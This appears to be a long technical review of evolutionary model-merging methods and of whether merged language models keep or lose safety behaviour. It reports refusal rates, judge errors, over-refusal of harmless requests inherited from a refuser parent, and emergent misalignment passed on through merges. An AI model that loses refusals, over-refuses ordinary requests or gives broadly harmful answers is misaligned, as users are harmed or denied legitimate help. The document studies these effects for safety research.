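Sakana's first method needs a person to decide which blocks of weights share a coefficient. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), also from Sakana, introduces M2N2, an algorithm that evolves those boundaries. At each step, M2N2 takes two models from an archive, picks a random point in the list of weights, and mixes the parents in one proportion before that point and in the opposite proportion after it. For example, the child might be 80% parent A before the point and 80% parent B after it. If the child outscores the worst model in the archive, it replaces that model. Later merges add more boundaries, so the recipes can grow more complicated when that helps.

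Merging uses up variety, as the leaderboard's family trees had shown. M2N2 protects it by making models share the credit for each question:

credit for a question = model's score / total score of all models in the archive

In an archive of 20 models, each model earns 0.05 points for a question that all of them get right, and a model earns a full point for a question that only it gets right. The algorithm also pairs each parent with a partner that does well where the parent fails.

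Abrantes and colleagues tried this on small networks that classify handwritten digits, starting from random weights. A standard genetic algorithm that merged models without sharing credit improved quickly, then stalled because its population ran out of variety. M2N2 kept improving and matched CMA-ES, which here had to adjust all 19,210 weights directly. The computation CMA-ES needs grows with the cube of the number of values it adjusts, so its ten runs took about 15 hours, compared with about one hour for M2N2.

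They also applied M2N2 to language and image models, and report that it preserved important capabilities that the fitness didn't include. That is encouraging, but the mechanism for protecting variety can't explain any safety behavior that survives, because sharing credit rewards rare skills only if some question tests them. If all the questions were about mathematics, a model in the archive that reliably refused harmful requests would get no credit for refusing.

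In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built on M2N2 by adding a fitness term that rewards models for having more weights at zero, regardless of skill. The zeros leave gaps for the other parent's weights to fill. The team merged a mathematics model with a multilingual one, and drew a new sample of search questions each time so that a candidate was less likely to keep winning because one set happened to suit it. The best version scored 79.8% on GSM8K, against 74.1% for plain task arithmetic. On a multilingual knowledge test, which covers the other skill the search was meant to combine, it scored 17.0% against task arithmetic's 18.7%, a drop small enough to be noise.

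### Learning where to look

CMA-ES proposes recipes by random sampling. Jiang and colleagues trained small neural networks to propose them instead. They started with ten experts, fine-tuned from one base model on different kinds of data, and gave each a merge coefficient. EvoGM then works in rounds:

1. Score 20 starting recipes, which include the equal average, single experts and random mixtures.
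2. Put the best 30% of all recipes so far into a group of winners and the others into a group of losers.
3. Train one network to turn a losing recipe into something close to the average winner, and another to turn winners back into losers.
4. Run the current recipes through the first network, score the results, and keep the best.
5. After a few repeats, replace the ten experts with the ten best merges and start the next round.

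The backward network keeps the proposals varied. If the forward network turned every losing recipe into the same one, the backward network could not recover the originals, and the training penalises that failure.

With a separate recipe for each of eight benchmarks, EvoGM had the best test score on five. With a single recipe for all eight, it averaged 38.0, against 37.5 for CMA-ES and 35.2 for the base model, so most of the gain came from searching at all rather than from EvoGM's learned proposals.

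Step 5 makes this an automatic version of the leaderboard's search over merges of merges. Sakana's weight search discards a bad recipe at the end of its generation, but EvoGM builds each round's merges from the previous round's ten winners. If all ten have lost a behaviour that the experts had, later rounds may be unable to recover it.

### Repeated generations and a leaderboard record

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, took repeated merging further. Their company, VIDRAFT in Seoul, released merges with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Each recipe has 14 numbers, including separate proportions for different parts of the network and for six blocks of layers. Before the search, the system runs 123 short prompts through both parents to estimate which weights matter for reasoning. For each block of weights, it then combines two suggestions for the second parent's share:

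share = τ × (share from the prompts) + (1 − τ) × (share from the recipe)

The trust τ is one of the 14 numbers, so the search also determines how much to rely on the prompts. To save time, it first ranks recipes by a quick proxy score without building the models. It then builds models from a few of the top-ranked recipes and runs them on reasoning benchmarks.

The main result is Darwin-27B-Opus, which scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It ranked sixth of 1,252 models on the benchmark's leaderboard in April 2026. Its parents were Qwen3.5-27B and a version of that model fine-tuned on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6.

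| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.5 |
| Version fine-tuned on Claude's reasoning | 86.2 |
| Simple average of the two | 86.1 |
| Darwin, ignoring the prompts (τ = 0) | 84.4 |
| Darwin, full system | 86.9 |

The benchmark has 198 questions, according to FINAL-Bench's model page, *Darwin-27B-Opus*. The lead over the better parent is therefore about one and a half questions, and the standard error from the choice of questions is 2.4 points. Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs and report a margin of 0.4 points, but repeating the same questions only averages out the randomness in the model's answers and can't correct for a set that happens to suit one model. They also don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the final model, which Sakana's team had, so some of the lead could come from selection.

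The comparison between versions of Darwin is also biased towards the full system, because Kim and colleagues changed τ without retuning the other 13 numbers, which the search had tuned to work with a τ of 0.56.

Evidence on later generations is thinner. FINAL-Bench's *Darwin-4B-David*, the developers' page for a second-generation merge, lists 58.6% for Google's original model and 85.0% for the merge, but no score for the generation in between. Kim and colleagues say the 85.0% came from a majority vote over eight answers. Voting alone can raise a score a lot, so the 26-point gain can't all be credited to evolution. A third-generation model, which took some of its layers from a different family, scored about 60%. FINAL-Bench's *Darwin-28B-Opus* reports 88.89% for a later merge, but under a "3-stage adaptive evaluation", so the score is hard to compare with the 86.9%.

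### What the scores contained

None of these teams reports sending harmful requests to its language models and counting the refusals.

| System | What the fitness contained | Nearest thing to a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | Correct answers to mathematics problems, with reasoning in Japanese | None; the paper leaves alignment out of its scope |
| MERGE³, by Mencattini and colleagues | Estimated accuracy on mathematics, or on ARC in four languages | None for the evolved models |
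| Mergenetic, by Minut and colleagues | Whatever the user chooses; ARC and Japanese mathematics in the demonstrations | None in the demonstrations |
| M2N2, by Abrantes and colleagues | Task scores, with credit shared between models | None in the digit experiments |
| Sparsity-aware evolution, by Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, multilingual knowledge and the number of zero weights | None in the main results |
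| EvoGM, by Jiang and colleagues | Validation score on one benchmark or on eight together | TruthfulQA and AbstainQA |
| Darwin, by Kim and colleagues | A proxy score, then reasoning benchmarks | TruthfulQA, 77.8% against 77.5% for the better parent |

Jiang and colleagues class TruthfulQA and AbstainQA as safety benchmarks, but a model could do well on both and still explain how to make a poison. TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions, and AbstainQA tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from its sources, and recommend choosing those sources carefully and testing the result.

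Their experiment with a single recipe for all eight benchmarks did include the two "safety" benchmarks in the fitness. On the test questions, AbstainQA rose from 10.1% for the base model to 13.0%, while TruthfulQA fell from 42.5% to 39.7%. Both changes are small and may be partly noise. But a search that adds several benchmarks into one score can select a recipe that scores worse on any one of them if gains on the others outweigh the loss.

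## The 2024 test of adding safety to the fitness score

In 2024 Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues at Samsung, the Saudi university KAUST and the University of Oxford ran Sakana's evolutionary search with and without safety data, and measured how often the merged models gave unsafe answers. They believed their paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, was the first to test the safety of merged models.

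One of the models the team tested was mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a hobbyist model with more than 3,000 downloads, made by merging seven models with DARE. It gave safe answers to only 53.0% of harmful prompts, while its parents' rates ranged from 61.8% to 93.0%. One parent, Marcoroni-7B-v3, which scored 79.2%, was the model that forum users suspected of spreading leaked mathematics questions. The merge also wasn't consistently better than its parents at other tasks, so the team ran its main experiments on merges that people would have more reason to use.

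### Writing the questions and answers

Hammoud and colleagues treated safety as one more skill for the search to optimise. This required example questions with reference answers for both safety and the specialist's subject. They had language models write 1,000 for each.

They built the safety set as follows:

1. A Dolphin model, which has little inclination to refuse, writes harmful questions on 14 topics, including weapons, financial crime and self-harm.
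2. Every parent model answers every question.
3. Llama Guard 2, a model from Meta that labels answers safe or unsafe, picks out the refusals.
4. The team chooses one refusal at random as the reference answer, and drops the question if no parent refused.

To build the expertise set, the team showed the specialist three sample questions from existing benchmarks, asked it for a new one, and then had it answer its own question. They removed duplicates, but the procedure has no step for checking the answers. A merge therefore scores well on this set if it answers like the specialist, even where the specialist is wrong.

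### The fitness formula

Akiba and colleagues had counted correct answers. Hammoud and colleagues used a finer measure, the cross-entropy loss, which depends on how probable the merged model finds each token of the reference answer. A token with probability p adds −ln p to the loss, so a token that the model considers 90% likely adds 0.11 and one that it considers 10% likely adds 2.30. A merge can improve its score by making a refusal more likely, even if it would still comply. The formula is

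fitness = safety term + α × expertise term

Each term is the negative of the average loss on its set of reference answers, so higher is better. The team set α to 0.3 in the main experiments, so a drop in the loss on refusals counts a little over three times as much as the same drop in the loss on the specialist's answers. For comparison, the team also ran the search with the expertise term alone.

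CMA-ES adjusted the merge coefficients and other settings of each merging method, such as density. A run took 100 steps and about 45 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors.

A simpler baseline was grid search, which tries every combination of a few preset values. For two-model merges with TIES or DARE-TIES, the team tried three coefficients and three densities, then reported the merge with the best accuracy in the specialist's subject. Grid search therefore also selects merges by skill, and the experiment includes no merges picked without regard to score.

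### Two pairs of parents

The first pair was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and MAmmoTH2, a specialist in science and mathematics. The second was Llama 3 8B Instruct and OpenBioLLM, a specialist in biology and medicine. Both chat models usually gave safe answers, but the specialists gave them much less often.

The safety test used 1,733 harmful prompts from *BeaverTails*, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Llama Guard 2 judged the models' answers. Accuracy comes from multiple-choice and similar questions in the specialist's subject. All figures are percentages.

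| Model | Mistral pair: safe answers | Mistral pair: accuracy | Llama pair: safe answers | Llama pair: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| TIES, expertise only | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| TIES, with safety term | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.9 | 53.3 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
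| DARE-TIES, expertise only | 60.6 | 51.7 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
| DARE-TIES, with safety term | 78.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 73.8 |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1 | 53.7 | 82.3 | 74.1 |
| SLERP, expertise only | 71.9 | 52.9 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| SLERP, with safety term | 77.6 | 54.0 | 90.7 | 74.2 |

With TIES, adding the safety term raised the safe-response rate by about 16 points in both pairs. In the Llama pair, it cut unsafe answers from 20.2% to 4.0%, making the merge nearly as safe as Llama. But the best merge in the Mistral pair gave safe answers only 78.3% of the time, 13 points below Mistral. Without the safety term, the TIES and DARE-TIES merges were slightly less safe than MAmmoTH2, the weaker parent.

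All nine merges of the Llama pair score between 73.2% and 74.2% on accuracy, but their safe-response rates range from 79.8% to 96.1%. Many different mixtures of these two models are about equally good at biology, so accuracy scores are of little use for distinguishing the safe ones from the unsafe ones. This is also why adding the safety term could move the search to a much safer mixture with little loss of accuracy.

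Hammoud and colleagues point out that the safety term raised accuracy for the Mistral pair, from 52.0% to 54.2% with TIES. They suggest that the extra data kept the search from settling on poor coefficients. Alternatively, giving the expertise set less influence may have helped because performance on that set was a poor predictor of benchmark accuracy.

In the Llama pair, SLERP was the only method whose expertise-only search produced a safer merge than its grid search did, 86.0% against 82.3%. SLERP has only one setting, the position on the arc between the two parents. The two merges differ in accuracy by a tenth of a point, so the grid search's choice of position was close to arbitrary and may have landed nearer the specialist. In the Mistral pair, SLERP's expertise-only merge was less safe than its grid-search merge, but only by 3.2 points, compared with 11.1 for TIES. SLERP can only produce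 mixtures between the two parents, so a search can do less harm to safety.

The team also tested LM-Cocktail, which sets each parent's share with a formula instead of a search. It measures each parent's loss on the example answers and gives the better predictors more weight:

share of model i = exp(−loss of i) / sum of exp(−loss) over all models

Two parents with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 would get shares of 62% and 38%. Using the expertise data alone, this method gave safe answers 92.6% of the time for the Llama pair, almost 13 points more than the evolutionary search with TIES on the same kind of data. Its accuracy was also higher, at 74.1%. Adding the safety data raised the safe-response rate to 94.1%. For the Mistral pair, it raised the rate from 72.5% to 74.4%. Without a search to guide, the safety data therefore made less difference, and the expertise data did less damage to safety.

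### Three parents

The largest loss came from merging Mistral, MAmmoTH2 and WizardMath, a model specialized for mathematics. The accuracy tests for this merge were ARC, which covers school science, and WinoGrande, which covers common sense.

| Model | Safe answers (%) | ARC (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 91.6 | 54.4 | 73.5 |
| WizardMath | 80.0 | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 70.6 |
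| TIES, grid search | 76.5 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| TIES, expertise only | 49.1 | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| TIES, with safety term | 76.6 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.8 | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| DARE-TIES, expertise only | 48.3 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| DARE-TIES, with safety term | 81.1 | 59.6 | 73.7 |

The expertise-only search with TIES produced a model that gave safe answers only 49.1% of the time, 16 percentage points below its least safe parent. The model can't just have copied MAmmoTH2's behaviour, because MAmmoTH2 is safer than the merged model.

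One possible explanation is overshooting. Both specialists refuse less than Mistral, the base model, so their task vectors probably contain changes that weaken refusals. Suppose a weight that supports refusing is 1.0 in Mistral and 0.4 in both specialists. Both task vectors then contain a change of −0.6 for that weight, and adding that change with a coefficient of 1.5 gives 0.1, lower than in any parent. The merge may instead have damaged the network more generally. The expertise-only TIES merge also did worse than MAmmoTH2 on ARC and worse than WizardMath on WinoGrande, which would fit either explanation.

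The safety term brought the TIES merge back up to 76.6%, 27.5 points above the expertise-only search, but grid search reached 76.5% with no safety data at all. For TIES, then, the safety term only reversed the safety loss caused by the expertise-only search. It helped more with DARE-TIES, reaching 81.1% against 72.8% for grid search, though the WinoGrande score dropped by 0.9 points. Even this merge was 10.5 points less safe than Mistral.

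LM-Cocktail did poorly here, scoring 62.3% without the safety data and 65.3% with it. Its shares always add up to 1, so overshooting can't explain those results.

### How much of the loss came from the expertise data?

The expertise set rewards merges that resemble the specialist. In a two-model merge, the specialist's task vector also carries its behavior on harmful requests. With a coefficient of 1 and no trimming, the TIES merge is exactly the specialist. That merge would score very well on the expertise term, because the specialist wrote the reference answers, and it would refuse as rarely as the specialist does. The expertise-only results for the Mistral pair fit this account, since they are close to MAmmoTH2's on both safety and accuracy. The Llama results fit it less well, because the merges were far safer than OpenBioLLM.

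Hammoud and colleagues tested better data on the Llama pair, merged with TIES. They replaced the specialist's invented questions with 1,000 real ones from the validation sets of the biology and medicine benchmarks, though models still wrote the answers. They also replaced the invented harmful questions with 1,000 from the BeaverTails training set, which is separate from the test prompts.

| Search | Invented questions: safe answers (%) | Real questions: safe answers (%) | Accuracy, invented → real (%) |
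|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 79.8 | 89.7 | 73.2 → 73.8 |
| With safety term | 96.0 | 96.2 | 73.6 → 73.8 |

Using real questions raised the expertise-only merge by 9.9 points to 89.3%, level with grid search, with no safety data in the fitness score. That gain is about three fifths of the 16.2-point gap between the two searches. So a large part of the damage in the main experiment came from a poor set of questions rather than from leaving safety out of the score. Leaving it out still mattered, because on real questions the safety term added another 6.5 points at the same accuracy.

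This makes the headline results a less reliable guide to other searches. Akiba and colleagues scored their merges against correct answers to mathematics problems, not another model's attempts, so a search like theirs may be more likely to produce a loss nearer the smaller figure. But the 2024 test used real questions with only one pair of models and one merging method. The three-model merge might have stayed far below its parents whatever questions were used.

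The invented safety questions, by contrast, worked almost as well as real ones. This is useful to a developer who has no suitable collection of harmful prompts. It also means the merge's good result on BeaverTails didn't depend on searching with questions from the same source.

### Changing the weight, the steps and the examples

The team varied the other choices on the same merge, Llama and OpenBioLLM with TIES and the safety term.

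| Setting | Safe answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment: α = 0.3, 100 steps, 1,000 examples per set | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| α = 1 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| 50 steps | 95.7 | 73.2 |
| 200 steps | 97.3 | 72.2 |
| 300 steps | 96.3 | 72.8 |
| 200 examples per set | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| 500 examples per set | 93.0 | 73.8 |

The weight α made the largest difference. At α = 1, where the two terms count equally, the merge was 7.1 points less safe and no more accurate, which made it about as safe as the grid-search merge, which used no safety data. Including safety in the fitness score is therefore not enough by itself, because a large expertise term can outweigh it. Results changed little for α up to 0.5, and accuracy stayed competitive even at α = 0, where the search used only the refusals. This is more evidence that many mixtures of these two models have nearly the same accuracy.

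Hammoud and colleagues chose an α of 0.3 because it gave the best accuracy on this merge, so the merge's reported scores benefit a little from tuning on those same scores. They used the same α for the other merges, though the Mistral pair might have done better with a different one.

Doubling the steps to 200 raised the safe-response rate to 97.3%, just below Llama's, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. At 300 steps both figures moved partway back. Hammoud and colleagues think that safety is harder to transfer and so needs more steps. A long search on expertise alone is more worrying because it might keep making the merged model less safe, but the ablation covers only the search with the safety term.

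The result with 500 examples is probably chance, since there is no obvious reason for it to be worse than the results with both 200 and 1,000. The paper gives one result per setting with no margin of error, and a second run could differ by a few points. With 1,733 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is only about one point at a safe-response rate of 75%. Gaps of 16 or 27 points are too large for either source of noise to explain, but the 3.7-point SLERP exception could be noise.

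### The judge and the prompts

Llama Guard 2 helped build the safety set and also scored the test results. It never scored candidates during the search, and the fitness score measured the probability of fixed refusals, so the search didn't optimise its verdicts directly. But its mistakes could still favour the merge in both the search and the test. If it accepts answers that open with a warning and then give some help, those answers can become reference refusals, the search will favour merges that produce them, and Llama Guard 2 will pass them again in the test. Scoring the test results with a second judge would have exposed this problem.

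It is uncertain how often Llama Guard 2 makes such mistakes on these prompts. It wrongly flagged 8.1% of safe answers in Meta's internal English test, according to Microsoft Azure's model card for its successor, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. It flagged only 2.1% of Llama's answers here in total, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of them, probably because plain refusals are easy to recognise. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 answers by hand and found only moderate agreement between Llama Guard 3 and the human labels. It scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while a different classifier scored 0.78.

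There is also no test of over-refusal, even though the safety term rewards refusals. The accuracy tests might not reveal the problem, because the software for multiple-choice tests like these usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. A model that would refuse a medical question in conversation can therefore still get the mark. The improvement from 79.8% to 96.0% could have come with some loss of willingness to answer legitimate questions.

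The harmful prompts were also fixed in advance, not adapted to get around refusals. Ma and colleagues criticise this kind of test, which nearly all research on merging and safety relies on. They found that merges with similar refusal rates on fixed prompts could differ greatly under attack. Safety training tends to act mostly on the first few words of an answer, and a model that declines a plain request may comply when an attacker rewords it. This matters for the safety term used here because its reference answers are refusals to plain questions, so the search may preserve little more than the opening apology.

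### A safe parent is required

The method can only preserve refusals that at least one parent already makes. A question that no parent refuses drops out of the safety set, and if most questions drop out, the method has little left to optimise. Hammoud and colleagues recommend testing every parent before merging. In their experiments, no merge was as safe as its safest parent, and the gap was much wider for Mistral than for Llama.

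The parents also need the same architecture and the same chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. All five models in the main experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now more than two years old. Newer models have had different and often more extensive safety training, which might survive merging better or worse.

### Later searches with a safety term

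Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer models, running the same search with and without the safety term. The closest later use of the recipe is in *The Forgotten Shield* (Zhao, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which worked with two 7-billion-parameter medical models that handle both text and images, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Medical fine-tuning had made Lingshu less safe than the general model it came from.

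They made a "safety vector" by deliberately removing the safety training from the original model and subtracting the result from the original. They removed the part of this vector that overlapped with the medical task vector, so that adding one would interfere less with the other. CMA-ES then chose how much of each to add, using

fitness = λ₁ × medical accuracy + λ₂ × safe-response rate

Unlike Hammoud and colleagues, they scored the candidates' own answers and used different judges, Qwen3Guard and DeepSeek-V3. Lingshu's safe-response rate on HarmBench rose from 47.5% to 90.5%, while its accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. HuatuoGPT-Vision's safe-response rate rose from 29.5% to 89.5%, and its exam accuracy fell from 53.3% to 53.1%.

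The gains are large and the losses small, as with the Llama pair. But Zhao and colleagues didn't run the search on medical accuracy alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the safety term contributed. They compared the search with three random choices of coefficients for Lingshu. The random merges varied widely on HarmBench, averaging 63.1%, but on MedSafetyBench, a collection of harmful medical requests, they averaged 90.0%, against 88.0% for the optimised merge. On a Chinese medical exam they averaged 44.0%, against 74.6%. Much of the safety gain seems to have come from adding the safety vector, and the search seems mainly to have preserved medical knowledge.

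Using a separate coefficient for each layer raised Lingshu's safety further, to 100% on HarmBench, but its accuracy on questions about medical images dropped from 67.4% to 58.1%. With more settings to adjust, the search found merges that gave up some skill for safety, the reverse of the trade-off in the expertise-only searches of 2024.

The closest recent comparison of evolution with and without a safety reward does not involve merging. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models that learned from a reward became better at reasoning but steadily became less likely to refuse harmful requests. A penalty for unsafe answers slowed this decline but also reduced the gains in reasoning. In the 2024 test, adding safety to the score barely reduced accuracy. The results may differ because merging combines skills that the parent models already have, whereas the models in the 2026 paper were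 still learning theirs.

New merging searches still leave safety out of their scores. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) searched for merges of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B models using separate scores for instruction following, mathematics and, in some runs, code. Their method accepts any score as an objective, so a developer could add a refusal test and run the missing comparison on these newer models.

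## What merged models inherit from their parents

Every merge in the 2024 test used settings found by a search, so the results combine the effects of selection and merging. Four studies from July to September 2026 come closer to isolating the effects of merging. They combined models under mostly fixed settings and measured which behaviours the merged models inherited, which corresponds to transmission rather than selection in the Price equation.

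### One safety expert among five

Kozodoi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services studied how long experts should train before a merge. They used Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, and trained each expert on 10,000 examples from its own field. The safety expert's examples came from BeaverTails. All the experts were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed.

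For each expert, the team found the training time that gave the lowest validation loss. It also saved checkpoints at other times, from a quarter of that length to five times as long. It then merged the five experts by five methods at each of eight lengths. The table shows each method's highest refusal rate on HarmBench across these lengths.

| Method | 0.8 billion (%) | 2 billion (%) | 4 billion (%) |
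|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 9.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Simple average | 8.5 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 10.0 | 30.5 | 50.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 23.5 | 45.5 | 61.5 |
| TIES | 24.0 | 36.0 | 68.5 |

Each figure is the best of eight results on the test prompts themselves, which makes every method look slightly better than it is. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, so the test probably had 200 prompts and a standard error of about three points. The gaps at 4 billion parameters are far larger.

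The greedy soup and the simple average had nearly the same mean refusal rate, at 11.0% and 10.9%. Across the 24 combinations of model size and training length, the soup refused less often than the average in 12, more often in 9 and equally often in 3. These results don't fit Kozodoi and colleagues' suggestion that the soup refused so rarely mainly because it drops the safety expert. If that were the main reason, the soup should have refused less often than the simple average, which always includes that expert.

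This doesn't rule out the greedy soup as the cause. A soup of two experts gives each half the weight, so soups that kept the safety expert would carry more of its changes than the simple average does, and soups that dropped it would carry none. A mix of both kinds of soup could produce the same mean. Isolating the cause would require forcing the safety expert into the soup and, separately, leaving it out of the simple average. Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how often the original models and the safety experts refuse on their own, so 25.5% could reflect most of what the safety expert learned, or barely more than the original model already refused.

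There is better evidence that the simple average dilutes the safety expert. Like the simple average, task arithmetic doesn't trim changes or settle conflicts between them, but it multiplied each task vector by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, whereas the average of five multiplies each by 0.2. When the 4-billion-parameter experts were merged at their lowest validation loss, the task arithmetic model refused 42.0% of the requests and the simple average refused 25.5%. The task arithmetic model was also the most accurate, averaging 58.2% on the other four skills, against 56.3% for the greedy soup, 51.1% for TIES and 48.1% for the simple average. Choosing the method by accuracy would therefore have produced a model that refused less often than the TIES model, which refused 53.5% of the requests, but more often than either kind of average.

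Longer training had opposite effects on different merging methods. At five times the usual length, the largest simple average refused 6.0% of requests, while TIES refused 64.0%. Kozodoi and colleagues think that overtrained experts pick up many small, idiosyncratic changes, which TIES discards and averaging keeps. They also think refusal is contained in a compact set of changes that survives the trimming. They recommend deliberately overtraining experts for a TIES merge, but this is risky for safety because tripling the training time cut the TIES merge's refusals from 36.0% to 16.5% in the 2-billion-parameter model.

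The study used one model family and one training recipe, and ran each random method only once. It also didn't test for over-refusal, so part of TIES's lead may come from refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones.

### A classifier merged with a refuser

A merge can also keep one kind of safety training and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model from Google. One copy learned to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, using the CARES benchmark. The other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, using the WildJailbreak dataset. The team then merged the two copies in equal parts by four methods.

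| Model | Correct harm level (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refuser's refusals but almost none of the classifier's ratings. Even the best merge scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four harm levels, probably because the merges often refused or chatted instead of naming a level. If so, they may still be able to tell mild harm from severe harm, and have lost only the habit of giving a rating. The classifier's 0.8% refusal rate is also easy to misread, because a model that answers a dangerous request with a harm rating hasn't refused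 but has done nothing dangerous.

The merges also inherited the refuser's excess caution. The original model refused 7.1% of harmless requests, while the merges refused 19.0% to 27.1%. A fitness score that counted only refusals of harmful requests would rank the DARE with TIES merge first, even though that merge answered the fewest harmless requests and had almost stopped giving ratings.

### Does the larger change win?

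Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the lengths of the two task vectors. A task vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. In every layer, the refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's. The refuser had trained on 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000, so the refuser had taken roughly 29 times as many steps. The two vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), so they did not oppose each other.

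Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give the geometry. Suppose two perpendicular task vectors are added together, and δ is the length of the shorter one divided by the length of the longer one. Then

cosine of the sum with the longer vector = 1/√(1 + δ²)

cosine of the sum with the shorter vector = δ/√(1 + δ²)

If the shorter vector is a quarter as long, these come to 0.97 and 0.24, so the combined change points almost entirely in the longer vector's direction. TIES adds to the imbalance because its trimming and sign election both favour large changes. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge, TIES chose the refuser's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

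Geometry doesn't fully explain the result of a plain average, though. Averaging halves both task vectors, whatever their length, so the classifier's change is still present at half strength. Size must therefore matter indirectly. Half of a large change may still be enough to make the model refuse, while half of a small one is too little to make it give ratings. Or the large change may disturb the network so much that the small one stops working. Merging the classifier with the original model, without the refuser, would help distinguish these explanations.

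Yoshida and colleagues tested how the length of a task vector affects merging in image classifiers. They merged eight fine-tuned versions of CLIP, then repeated the merge after training one of the eight with a learning rate ten times higher, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Every merging method did worse. For TIES on the smaller network, average accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.1%. The team then shrank the long vector and briefly trained the resulting model to reproduce the answers it gave before the shrinking. With that model in the merge, accuracy recovered to 73.1%.

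The extra training is needed because shrinking a task vector also weakens the skill it adds. *Task Alignment* (2026), another study of vision models, likewise found that long task vectors dominate an average, and that scaling them all to the same length does not fix this effectively.

Choudhary and colleagues ran a similar check by training a second refuser on only 9,000 examples, to match the classifier. The share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. If size alone explained the result, the ratings should have recovered.

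| Model | Correct harm level, full → matched data (%) | Harmful requests refused, full → matched data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser alone | 0.8 → 0.4 | 88.0 → 77.0 |
| Plain average | 12.7 → 10.5 | 81.1 → 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 → 10.5 | 81.2 → 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 → 0.4 | 82.2 → 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 → 20.0 | 85.3 → 29.2 |

With three of the four methods, the ratings didn't recover at all. Only DARE with TIES reversed the earlier result, getting 20.0% of the ratings right, the highest of any merge, while its refusals dropped almost to the original model's level. Choudhary and colleagues think the rerun supports the size explanation, but note that the second refuser was also weaker on its own, so size and strength changed together. DARE also drops changes at random, so another draw might have given a different result.

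The rerun is weaker support than that, because the account failed to predict the results under three methods. An alternative explanation is that ratings are more fragile than refusals, since a rating has to name the right level in a recognisable form, whereas a refusal can start with the same few words every time. A better test would be the team's own proposal to equalise the lengths of the two full-data task vectors and merge them again.

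The same study shows that the parts of its parents a merge keeps can be a misleading guide to its behaviour. The team worked out which of the network's 104 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, each model needed. The plain average still depended on 82% of the heads that only the refuser had needed and 43% of those that only the classifier had needed, which fits its behaviour. The full-data DARE-TIES merge depended on 29% of the refuser-only heads and 60% of the classifier-only heads, yet it refused more than any other merge and gave almost no correct ratings.

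### Misalignment in one parent or in both

The inherited behaviours described so far were trained deliberately, but fine-tuning can also have unintended side effects. A model trained on bad medical advice, for instance, may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) asked whether merged models inherit it.

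The researchers used public adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The two had learned different narrow behaviours but showed the same broad misalignment. The researchers merged the two adapters, then merged one of them with a benign adapter scaled to the same size. A judge model rated the answers. A figure of 100% for the misaligned pair would mean the merge was as misaligned as the weighted average of its parents.

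| Merge | Partner's share 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 19% | 0% |

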